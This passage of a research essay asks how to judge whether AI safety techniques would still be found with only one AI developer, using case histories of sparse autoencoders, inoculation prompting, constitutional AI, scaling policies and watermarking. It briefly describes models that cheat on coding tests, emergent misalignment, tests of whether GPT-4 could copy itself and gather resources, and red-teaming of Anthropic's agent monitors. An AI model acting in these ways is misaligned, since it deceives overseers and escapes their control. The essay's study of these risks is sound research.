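All of these rates include rediscoveries by rival companies as well as by everyone else in the field, so we have to subtract the rivals' share before applying the rates to a world with one AI developer. We can't estimate that share from these studies, because most don't record where the second finder worked, and biology has no small group of companies that alone can run the largest experiments.

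None of the studies counts discoveries in machine learning, where researchers post papers within weeks, talk to each other constantly and change employers often. These habits should make duplicate discoveries more common, but they also make it harder to tell which duplicates are independent. A count of machine learning discoveries, with a consistent rule for when two techniques are the same, would be more useful than any of the adjustments above.

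Repeated discovery is even harder to measure for published safety policies, because no database contains the policies that companies thought of but never issued. With policies, a developer is also more likely to fail to adopt an available idea than to fail to think of it, and data on how often biologists beat each other to protein structures are almost no help in estimating that risk.

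## Finding out whether a technique had independent inventors

The yearly rates above are starting estimates for a technique whose history nobody has looked into. Most AI techniques are described in papers, which carry dates and list collaborators, funders and the people who read the drafts. From these we can often work out who else had the technique, when they had it, and whether they learned of it from someone else.

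### Dating the technique and searching for matches

Evaluators should first find four dates: when somebody stated the idea, when somebody showed it working on any system, when somebody showed it working on a large model, and when a company used it in a product. Different groups often take different steps. If a university group stated and demonstrated an idea two years before a company scaled it up, a single developer would have had two years to read the paper, and it would have had the computers needed for the remaining steps. The company's absence would matter much more if it had taken all four steps itself and nobody else had written about the idea.

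The dates should come from each paper's earliest public version, because researchers revise their papers and conferences publish them months later. Even then, the researchers may have had the idea before that version appeared.

Work from before the first demonstration of a technique turns up in the reference lists of the papers that made it famous, and work from shortly afterwards turns up among papers that cite the same predecessors. If a machine learning project typically takes about three months, a group that publishes three weeks after another could hardly have got the whole project from the other's paper. A group that publishes a year later could have. It may still be independent, but showing that takes stronger evidence, such as a dated draft, a talk or a code repository from before the first publication. The search will miss people who gave up when they saw the first paper, so finding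 no other inventors is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Testing independence

Once there are two or more candidates, evaluators should check whether they shared authors, supervisors, funders or a training programme, whether either group gave talks or circulated drafts before publishing, and whom each group thanked. A shared supervisor could easily have carried the idea from one group to the other, but a shared funder is much weaker evidence that the idea spread, because a few foundations pay for much of the AI safety research outside companies. Acknowledgements are often the most useful evidence, since authors tend to thank people who read their drafts, although they seldom explain what they learned from those readers.

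The single-developer comparison removes the rivals and keeps the outsiders. An outside group that never spoke to any other inventor might still have started from a rival's paper or run its experiments on a rival's model, so evaluators should also trace what each outside inventor took from the rivals and whether it could have got the same thing elsewhere.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to work out what a language model represents internally. The model's neurons, the units its calculations pass through, are hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features (recognisable properties of the text)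 than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this. It takes the list of neuron activations, x, converts it into a usually longer list of non-negative numbers, c, and rebuilds x from c. Training minimises the following quantity:

squared error of the rebuilt x + α × (sum of the numbers in c)

The second term pushes most of the numbers in c to zero, and α sets how strongly. If the method works, each number that stays above zero stands for one feature.

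Two papers published within three weeks of each other showed the method working on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. They studied two small public models and found the features easier to interpret than single neurons or the output of standard statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in the later layers. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published on 4 October. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. Both teams minimised the same two terms, so their methods match even under a fairly narrow description.

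Both papers have a forerunner, so they may be less independent than their dates suggest. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, on 13 December 2022. The three worked at Conjecture, a private AI safety company in London. They generated artificial data from features they had chosen and found, to their slight surprise, that a very simple autoencoder recovered those features. Their results on a real six-layer language model were unclear.

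Cunningham and colleagues say that they built on this report. Sharkey supervised their project and is one of the September paper's five authors, so the paper and Conjecture's report belong to the same line of work.

It is harder to measure how much Anthropic drew on others' work. Its researchers had published a paper on superposition in September 2022 that listed dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as one of three ways to recover the features. Conjecture's report responded to that paper. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. They call Cunningham's project a parallel investigation.

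However, the people involved were in contact throughout. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, commented on Conjecture's report before it came out. An outside replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, mentions that he had repeated Conjecture's result by 2 June 2023. Four of the September paper's five authors commented on Anthropic's paper. The idea therefore seems to have one origin, in an exchange between Anthropic and Conjecture, with two teams then demonstrating it separately on language models.

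Going by publication dates alone, Anthropic was almost ten months behind Conjecture, which is probably wrong. Bricken and colleagues report that at least seven of them had tried dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders on toy problems and small image models, but they give no dates for this work. They had also spent a lot of time trying to train models without superposition, and gave up when they found that single neurons could still respond to several things. The published papers don't show whether Anthropic's experiments with autoencoders began before or after Bricken read Conjecture's draft.

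Unpublished company work is easy to overlook. This matters most when the company is the one developer left in the imagined world, because its unpublished work is direct evidence of what it could have found alone. A rival's unpublished work matters less because it would not exist in that world.

This case also has smaller dating errors. Cunningham and colleagues cite Conjecture's report as a 2023 work, although it appeared in 2022. *Minor sparse coding update*, the slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge for a follow-up, dates the new experiments to January and February 2023, but the post that released them, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, did not appear until 30 April. The September paper also has a conference version with a different first author, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,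 which someone counting carelessly would treat as a third discovery. One reviewer who commented on Conjecture's report mistook it for a reproduction of Anthropic's later work.

Cunningham's team were outsiders. They listed affiliations with EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), MATS (a training programme for new safety researchers), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour). Conjecture is harder to classify. It was a private company with proprietary code, but it did not train frontier models, so a comparison that removes only the frontier developers would still include it.

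How much the outsiders could have done depends on when the rivals drop out. If they drop out just after September 2022, the outsiders would still have Anthropic's paper on superposition and the two models that Cunningham and colleagues used, which EleutherAI itself had released. They would need another way to score the features, because their scoring method came from OpenAI and relied on GPT-4. If the rivals drop out several years earlier, the outsiders would also lose the paper that prompted the effort. Parts of the method would remain, since other researchers had already applied sparse autoencoders to word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), and Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a 12-layer language model in 2021.

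If Anthropic is the one remaining developer, the loss looks small. In a comment under the interim report, Sharkey later estimated that the report had brought Anthropic's line of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. He gives no calculation and was judging his own work, but even four months is a short delay.

Outsiders would have found it harder to apply the technique to a large model. Bricken and colleagues calculate that an autoencoder for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the original model. Anthropic did not report results from one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, until May 2024. Outsiders can therefore account for the first demonstration on a language model but not the first on a large one, which a single developer interested enough in the problem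 could have paid for itself.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is for training data that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. Suppose every answer in a set of coding exercises cheats by returning the exact value the test checks for. A model trained on these answers learns to cheat. If researchers add an instruction to cheat to each exercise during training, then leave it out when they use the model, the model cheats much less. This is probably because a model already following an instruction to cheat needs to change less to match the data.

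Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) posted separate papers on this idea, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, within days of each other in early October 2025. A joint post, *Inoculation prompting*, announced both and was online by 9 October.

Wichers and colleagues explain that Daniel Tan suggested the shared name when they discovered that both teams were testing the same idea. The name therefore shows that the teams had been in contact, but it isn't evidence of whether they found the method separately.

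The small gap between the papers' release dates is no better as evidence, because the teams chose it. According to a footnote in the joint post, they learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed on a name and coordinated the release. One team could have finished well before the other and waited, so the close dates don't show that the idea was almost bound to appear then.

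The only remaining evidence is the participants' own account. It supports separate work until some late point, though nobody gives the date the teams learned of each other. I would accept it, since both teams tell the same story and neither claims to have been first.

The two teams also had much in common before they made contact. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had helped write a February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, which showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which is inoculation prompting, though the paper did not call it that. Both teams cite that result.

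A later paper had introduced preventative steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a bad trait during training so that the model has less reason to learn it. Henry Sleight co-wrote both that paper and the one by Wichers and colleagues. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the Wichers paper, for feedback and discussion. They don't say when this happened, and it may have been after the teams had found out about each other.

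Both teams came from a small community that already knew the main effect, and each needed only a short step to turn it into a general technique. Their separate efforts are good evidence that this step was easy to take by 2025, but they don't amount to two inventions from scratch.

A search by name would miss a third paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025). Its method is to collect a model's answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model as though it had given those answers to prompts that permit misbehaviour. Both inoculation teams cite the paper as closely related concurrent work. In a post from 14 October 2025, the inventors of recontextualization also relate it to context distillation, an older practice of generating answers with helpful instructions in the prompt and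 then training the model to give them without the instructions. A search by method would find all of this work, but it would not add a third independent inventor, because Nevan Wichers, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz co-wrote both the recontextualization paper and the paper by Wichers and colleagues.

Evaluators who compare the papers in detail should also use the first versions. Wichers and colleagues revised theirs on 27 October, adding new tests of how well their models follow instructions. They ran these tests after readers of the joint post raised the question.

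Tan's team were all outsiders, working at University College London, McGill University, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (a nonprofit). In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog dated 16 October, Wichers and colleagues describe their research as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, but only two of the eleven authors list Anthropic as their employer. The others were fellows or came from MATS, Redwood Research and Constellation, a research centre. The fellowship would not have existed without Anthropic, but most of the team would still have been working on AI safety somewhere. It would be safest to count this team as part of a rival developer and credit outsiders only with the Tan team's work.

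Even Tan's team depended on the companies for models. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1, which they trained further through a service that OpenAI sells, so outsiders could test the technique on a large commercial model only because a rival let them. The team also repeated the basic experiments on a much smaller open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and got similar, in some ways stronger, results. Wichers and colleagues ran their training on open models from Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and Google.

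The outsiders would therefore still easily find the technique if there were only one western developer and Chinese developers kept releasing models. If only one organisation in the world trained frontier models, the outsiders would need it to release a model or sell access to one. Otherwise they would have to use the small models that nonprofits can afford to train, which would probably be enough to show the effect but not to show that it matters for the models people use.

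### Training against written principles

In the third case, two companies trained chatbots against rules written in ordinary language. DeepMind announced its research chatbot Sparrow on 22 September 2022 and posted the paper six days later. Human raters tried to make Sparrow break one of 23 rules and judged whether it had. DeepMind used those judgements to train Sparrow. Anthropic posted its paper on constitutional AI on 15 December 2022. In that method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. An AI model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful.

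Whether these are the same technique depends on the description. "Training a model on judgements about whether it broke written rules" covers both, while "letting an AI model apply the rules" covers only Anthropic's. Which description is right depends on the safety benefit. If the benefit is that outsiders can read and criticise the rules, the broader description is right. If it is that a company can check far more answers than it could pay people to read, only Anthropic's method counts. An even broader description, such as "judging answers by written instructions", would be too broad because it would include almost all RLHF, where companies normally give their raters written guidelines. A search for the word "constitution" would be too narrow because it would miss Sparrow.

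The two papers appeared eleven weeks apart, which is close to the length of a typical project, so the dates don't settle whether Anthropic got anything from DeepMind. Constitutional AI has about fifty authors and builds on Anthropic's earlier training work, and most of it was probably under way before September. Constitutional AI cites Sparrow and notes that DeepMind's division of harm into separate areas resembles its own use of principles. Anthropic's researchers had therefore read the Sparrow paper by December, but they could have added the comparison while writing up. An internal proposal or early list of principles dated before 22 September would be better evidence of independent invention.

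The companies also had a common starting point. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later co-wrote the constitutional AI paper, wrote the best-known early paper on RLHF in 2017 with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and others. Both methods adapt RLHF, so some resemblance was likely even if neither team knew what the other was doing. I would treat the use of AI judgements as Anthropic's own contribution. I think the two companies probably arrived at the use of written rules independently, but this is unproven.

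But both finders were frontier developers, so neither is an outside inventor. If DeepMind is the surviving developer, it had written rules but would still have needed to let a model apply them. If Anthropic survives, it had both the rules and a model applying them. If OpenAI or a government laboratory survives, both finders disappear, and proving that they were independent would show only that the idea was within reach of well-equipped companies in 2022. Evaluators would then need to look for outside work on written rules from before September 2022. If they found none, they would have to fall back on a general rate of discovery with the rivals' share removed.

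## Tracing techniques to universities and nonprofits

If a third company were the only developer left, both companies that trained chatbots on written rules would be gone, but inventors at universities and nonprofits would remain. A technique that one of these inventors published by the cutoff date would not count as missed, even if the developer ignored it.

Few techniques come entirely from outside the companies, though. A university may supply the idea while a company does the engineering, or a nonprofit may do most of the work on a model that a company provided, so evaluators have to credit each part separately.

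### Following the credits backwards

Evaluators can most easily start from the product or policy that a company adopted. Its announcement, and any paper behind it, will usually credit earlier work, which will credit work before it. Evaluators can follow these credits back until the sources no longer mention the feature that makes the technique useful for safety. Starting from a supposed inventor is riskier because it tends to turn up only the work that followed from that inventor.

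The four dates from the previous section mark the idea, proof of concept, scaling and product stages. For a policy, the product stage is when a company publicly commits to it.

For each stage, evaluators should record who did the work, when, and who employed them at the time. Researchers change jobs, so going by an inventor's current employer can credit a university with a company's idea. Evaluators should also record what each party took from others, such as a model, computing time, money or a suggestion. Then they can leave out the rival developers and see which stages have nobody left. For a frontier developer, having nobody at the idea stage is a bigger problem than having nobody at the scaling stage, which is a fairly small gap.

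A company gives up some prestige when it credits someone else with a technique, so its statement is better evidence than the originator's own claim. A missing credit proves little, because companies often release products without explaining where the ideas came from.

### Capability evaluations and scaling policies

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. Frontier safety policies depend on these tests. Much of the early work on both the tests and the policies came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The team later became a separate nonprofit called METR.

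In the GPT-4 system card, its account of the model's risks and safety testing, OpenAI wrote that ARC had early access to several versions of the model. ARC assessed whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI did not let ARC fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. On 17 March 2023 the ARC team, whose website METR inherited, posted an update that also covered its tests of Anthropic's Claude. In such tests, a program gives the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of possible actions. The model chooses an action, the program returns the result, and the cycle repeats while a person watches and can step in.

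ARC contributed tests of whether a model could act on its own in ways that would be hard to stop. It did not invent testing before release, and it was one of several groups of outside experts OpenAI had invited.

The team's leader, Beth Barnes, argued in a talk (Barnes, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*) that evaluations were a promising way to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Asterisk's interview about the tests, the evaluator said the team was still drafting standards for when to tell a company not to release a model.

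The idea of a scaling policy seems to have come from ARC Evals (now METR), although Anthropic published first. Anthropic released its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general idea. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its approach, and thanked the team for its help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities. ARC Evals had been consulting several parties before it published, and it credits Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, with much of the content and design. METR says it prototyped an approach that many developers then adopted. This is METR's account of its own work, but Anthropic's statement supports it.

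Under the framework, a developer should name the dangerous abilities and the safeguards for them, and state how it will test for those abilities and what it will do if its safeguards fall short. In one example, a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon. A developer that could not stop users from getting such help would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If its security was too weak to prevent theft of the model, it would also have to stop building more models with that ability.

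The idea came from a nonprofit, and Anthropic turned it into specific commitments. It added a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, and required its board to approve any changes. Other companies could have written similar details. Only a company can bind itself to such commitments, though, and the idea's nonprofit origin is weak evidence about whether a lone developer would have done so.

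One part of the framework exists only because companies compete. ARC Evals worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones pushed ahead. It suggested that a company could reserve the right to continue if other developers' progress created unacceptable risks and everything else had failed, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. A developer with no competitors anywhere could make a stricter promise without this exception. But ARC Evals also expected policies to improve as outsiders compared several companies' versions, which they couldn't do with only one developer.

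### Watermarking generated text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognise the text. It could help teachers spot essays that students did not write, or websites identify propaganda generated in bulk.

OpenAI's version came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who was a visiting scientist at OpenAI when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which Aaronson posted on 28 November 2022, describes the scheme in some detail. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the company's server picks one at random according to those probabilities.

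The scheme replaces the random pick with a pseudorandom one, which looks random to anyone without a secret key. If several tokens are equally likely, the server picks the one with the highest score under a secret function of that token and the few before it. Someone with the key can add up the scores over a whole text, and if the total is far above average, the model probably wrote it. The model's probabilities stay the same, so the text is no worse. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, had already built a working prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal.

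Two months later, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, presented another method. All six worked at the University of Maryland. Their method uses the previous token to set a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount before the model chooses. Where many words would do, the model tends to choose a green one, but where only one word fits, it still chooses that word. A person who knows nothing about the lists uses green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The test for a watermark is therefore:

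z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In the paper's opening example, γ is 0.25 and 28 of 36 tokens are green, when 9 would be expected by chance. That gives a z of about 7, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

"A Watermark for Large Language Models" reports experiments run mainly on OPT-1.3B, a small model that Meta had released publicly. At one setting, using passages of about 200 tokens and a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages and wrongly flagged at most one human passage in about 500. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, such as memorised text. The experiments needed an open model but not a frontier one. Meta would be a rival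 in most versions of the comparison, but the nonprofit EleutherAI had also released models of a suitable size.

The Maryland team may not have started independently, since its members could have read the November lecture. But unlike Aaronson's method, theirs changes the model's probabilities. Leaving the probabilities unchanged was the feature he was proudest of, and a team copying him would probably have kept it. This basic difference is therefore modest evidence of separate work.

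Aaronson's work on watermarking also shows why it matters what an employer contributed. He was a university professor who had spent most of his career on quantum computing, but he began this work at OpenAI. The company had recruited him to see whether complexity theory could help a weak checker verify the claims of a much stronger AI. He chose watermarking partly because OpenAI could use it in GPT. Without OpenAI, he would probably not have been working on the problem, so the invention should be credited mostly to the company.

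OpenAI never used the scheme. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company feared, among other things, that customers would dislike the watermark and switch to a competing model. He added in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that OpenAI was wary of offering a public detector because attackers could use it too. Google DeepMind did put a watermark into Gemini, as part of its SynthID system. Aaronson describes it as extremely similar to his own proposal, though he has an obvious stake in the resemblance. Google requires people to apply to use the detector and, he says, has granted access sparingly, so teachers benefit little.

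Competition therefore had opposite effects at the product stage. Fear of losing customers to a rival helped keep the watermark out of ChatGPT, and a single developer would have had much less to fear. But with several companies, one company's refusal did not stop the others from using a watermark. If OpenAI were the only developer, it would no longer worry about rivals but would still worry about attackers, and it is hard to say which concern weighed more.

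Lack of knowledge is a less likely obstacle. The watermarking paper by Kirchenbauer and colleagues won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, so any developer with a research staff would have heard of it. But outsiders could not deploy the technique themselves, because only the company running a model can watermark its output.

### How much safety research comes from universities

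Counting papers gives a broader view than two cases. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most comparisons divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors were from OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

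| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers, undivided | 795 | 383 |
| Safety and reliability papers, by share of authors | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, by share of authors | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations to all generative AI papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per generative AI paper | 22 | 78 |

The universities produced about 63% of the safety papers after this adjustment, but the companies' work attracted more attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a generative AI paper had at most about a 2% chance of being among the most-cited 1% if it came from the universities, and around a 9% chance if it came from the companies. They call this a 4.5-fold increase in the odds,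 but 4.5 is the ratio of the probabilities, and the odds ratio is about 4.8.

These figures may understate or overstate the companies' contribution. The data omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 citations by almost three quarters. The study also counts work on making models helpful and functional as safety research, so some of the companies' papers may be closer to product development. It has no group for nonprofits and covers only six universities, so it excludes the Maryland watermarking paper and work that METR did alone.

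Citations also measure how much other researchers used a paper, not who had the idea. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies then refine. The 37% of safety papers they attribute to the five companies includes papers by whichever developer survives, so its rivals' share is lower. The counts are good evidence that much safety research would continue without the rivals, but they don't show which techniques it would include.

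The companies concentrate on aligning and testing models before release, while most research on ethics and bias comes from universities. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation, and the companies published 8. A lone developer would probably neglect these subjects too, but there is little evidence from the existing companies that competition fixes the neglect.

### Outsiders' dependence on the companies

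Defenders of rivalry can reply that these outsiders are less independent than they appear. They study models that companies build, often with free computing, and many used to work for the companies. Without the companies, they argue, much of the outside research would disappear.

How serious this is depends on the technique. Watermarking worked on a model that anyone could download. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are a harder case, because those capabilities may appear only in the most capable models. The evaluator in Asterisk's interview was not concerned about models much smaller than GPT-4. ARC Evals needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-4, though it could have proposed a scaling policy without access to the model.

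The companies also hold most of the data on how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues list conversation logs, reports of safety incidents and the data used for further training, none of which outsiders can normally see. Universities that work with the companies often need approval to publish. A technique that responds to a problem visible only in this data would be very hard for outsiders to find.

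METR does not accept funding from AI companies, or donations that their employees make or direct. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK AI Security Institute and other sources. But it does use significant amounts of free access to the companies' models. A single developer could provide the same access at little cost, or withdraw it.

Staff move both ways between AI companies and outside institutions. Christiano worked at OpenAI before founding ARC, and Aaronson returned from OpenAI to Texas, where a foundation grant pays for his group on AI alignment. If the rivals had never existed, some outside researchers would have lacked the experience that shaped their work, though they would still have it if the rivals had disappeared only recently. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* explains that METR has to pay enough to hire people who could work at a frontier company. With fewer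 companies competing for staff, nonprofits might find it easier to hire.

The single developer is also a company and could share its models. Outsiders would therefore lose only if it shared less than several developers do now, and the reply about dependence has to assume this.

Access has improved a good deal since 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that in its early work with the companies, ARC had non-public access and computing credits but no formal commitments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. None of them could veto the public report, whereas some earlier agreements required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

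The report also shows that the arrangement was fragile. Any company could leave without METR announcing it, and could redact information about itself. METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither central to its assessment nor easy to defend, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An evaluator with only one company to study would depend on that relationship even more. If that company left quietly, there would be no report, and the public might never learn that anyone had planned one.

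Outsiders might be more likely to get useful access when there are more companies. Suppose each of four companies has a 40% chance of giving outsiders useful access in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.6^4, or about 87%, compared with 40% for a single developer. For a technique that requires access, the outsiders' discovery rate of 0.20 in the earlier example would fall to about 0.17 with four companies and 0.08 with one. The advantage of having four companies shrinks if they follow each other's lead or respond to the same laws, and it disappears if they always make the same choice.

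A single developer's willingness to share might also differ from 40%. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' secrecy partly to competition and partly to fear of lawsuits, and cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less research for competitive reasons. A developer without competitors would have less reason to hide its methods, but it would still face lawsuits and would gain less from appearing more open than others.

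Other recent access did not obviously come from competition. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. METR says an Anthropic employee started the collaboration. If there were only one developer, it could also have an employee who wanted outside scrutiny, though it would help if management agreed.

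Rules could make outsiders' access less dependent on developers' goodwill. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A government that merged the companies could require the resulting developer to meet such a standard, which might give outsiders more reliable access than the voluntary arrangement of 2026. If it instead ran the project under military secrecy, outsiders would probably have only published papers and open models.

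## What adoption lags show

When several companies adopt the same technique one after another, defenders of rivalry see companies pushing each other to do better, while sceptics see an idea that everybody was about to have anyway. The adoption lag, the time between one developer's first public use of a technique and another's, can help decide between these explanations. But lags also depend on other things, such as government deadlines and the choice of dates to compare.

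### Building the timeline

Evaluators should define a practice before compiling a timeline of its adoption, just as they should fix the description of a technique in advance. Frontier safety policies have many borderline cases. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, leaves out IBM, which only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. But it includes Cohere, which sells models to businesses and wrote its framework mainly about risks to those customers.

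Fewer policies qualify under a stricter definition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards. Eight contain conditions for halting a model's development, and seven contain both.

Evaluators also need to use the same kind of dated evidence for every company. For a policy, the obvious choice is the date of first publication, but many lists give the date of the latest version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, gives 15 April 2025 for OpenAI's framework. Anyone who mistook this for the date of the first version would put OpenAI 19 months behind Anthropic, when the real gap was three months. Drafts cause a similar problem. xAI, Elon Musk's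 AI company, published a draft in February 2025 and a full version that August, so it was 17 months behind Anthropic if drafts count and 23 if they don't. Excluding drafts would also exclude OpenAI's first version, which it called a beta.

The timeline should list every developer that could have adopted the practice, whether or not it did. A company that began training frontier models in 2025 should join the list in 2025, because it had no earlier chance to adopt the practice. Companies that have not adopted it when the timeline ends stay on the list as open cases.

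### Why open cases matter

Nobody knows the final lag of an open case, only that it is at least as long as the time that has already passed. Leaving these companies out makes adoption look faster than it was, because the slowest ones are missing from the average. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use a survival curve known as the Kaplan–Meier curve, which here gives the share of developers that still lack the practice after t months:

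share still without it = the product, over every adoption date up to t, of (1 − a / n)

On each date, a is the number of developers that adopt, and n is the number on the list that had not adopted until then. Suppose six developers could follow the first one:

| Month | Event | Still without it beforehand | Share without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One adopts | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 8 | One adopts | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
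| 10 | One stops training frontier models | 4 | 67% |
| 17 | One adopts | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 30 | The timeline ends | 2 | 44% |

The median lag is the month when the curve reaches or passes 50%, which here is month 17. The median over the three adopters alone is 8 months.

The company that left in month 10 counts in the first two steps and then drops out of the calculation. This is fair only if its leaving was unrelated to how likely it was to adopt. If cautious companies tend to run out of money sooner, the curve will show the group adopting more slowly than it did.

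### The spread of frontier safety policies

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, published theirs in the middle of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, did so in or around February 2025. METR (2025) counted all twelve that March and again in December. In March 2026, GovAI still counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic.

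The curve needs a list of developers that nobody chose for having adopted. The nine in the AI Safety Index are a reasonable start, since the Future of Life Institute graded companies with and without frameworks. Leaving out Anthropic, eight could have followed:

| Developer | First framework | Lag after Anthropic | Share of the eight still without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 months | 88% |
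| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 months | 75% |
| Meta and xAI | February 2025 | 17 months | 50% |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None by June 2026 | More than 32 months | 50% |

The median lag is 12.5 months among the four adopters and 17 months from the curve. Even the 17-month figure is fragile, because the curve only just reaches 50%. Adding one more company without a framework, such as the Chinese developer MiniMax, would leave 56% without one, so there would be no median yet.

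A longer list of companies gives a different result. Twenty companies have signed an international promise to publish a framework. Removing Anthropic and adding DeepSeek and Alibaba leaves 21 possible followers, 11 of which have adopted a framework. Both medians on this list are 17 months, because seven of the eleven adopters published at almost the same time. So many nearly identical lags suggest that something other than the companies' own interest in the idea determined when they published.

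### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. These commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include publishing a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later.

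The 17-month lags consist of eight months from Anthropic's policy to the Seoul announcement and nearly nine months from the announcement to the deadline. If the governments had allowed six more months, many of these lags would probably have been 23 months, though the companies would have understood the idea just as early. Only OpenAI's lag was clearly unaffected by the Seoul deadline, since Google DeepMind published four days before the announcement and preparations for the summit may have influenced its timing.

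It is unclear what this implies for a single developer. Governments could still ask the only company for a framework. But by the time of the summit, three companies had shown that such a document was possible, and the governments' request closely resembles what those companies had published. Without the rivals, the governments might have asked for less, or asked later.

The deadline also did not work on everyone, since eight of the twenty signatories have no framework on METR's list. All eight had promised to carry out the idea, so their long lags cannot mean that they failed to think of it.

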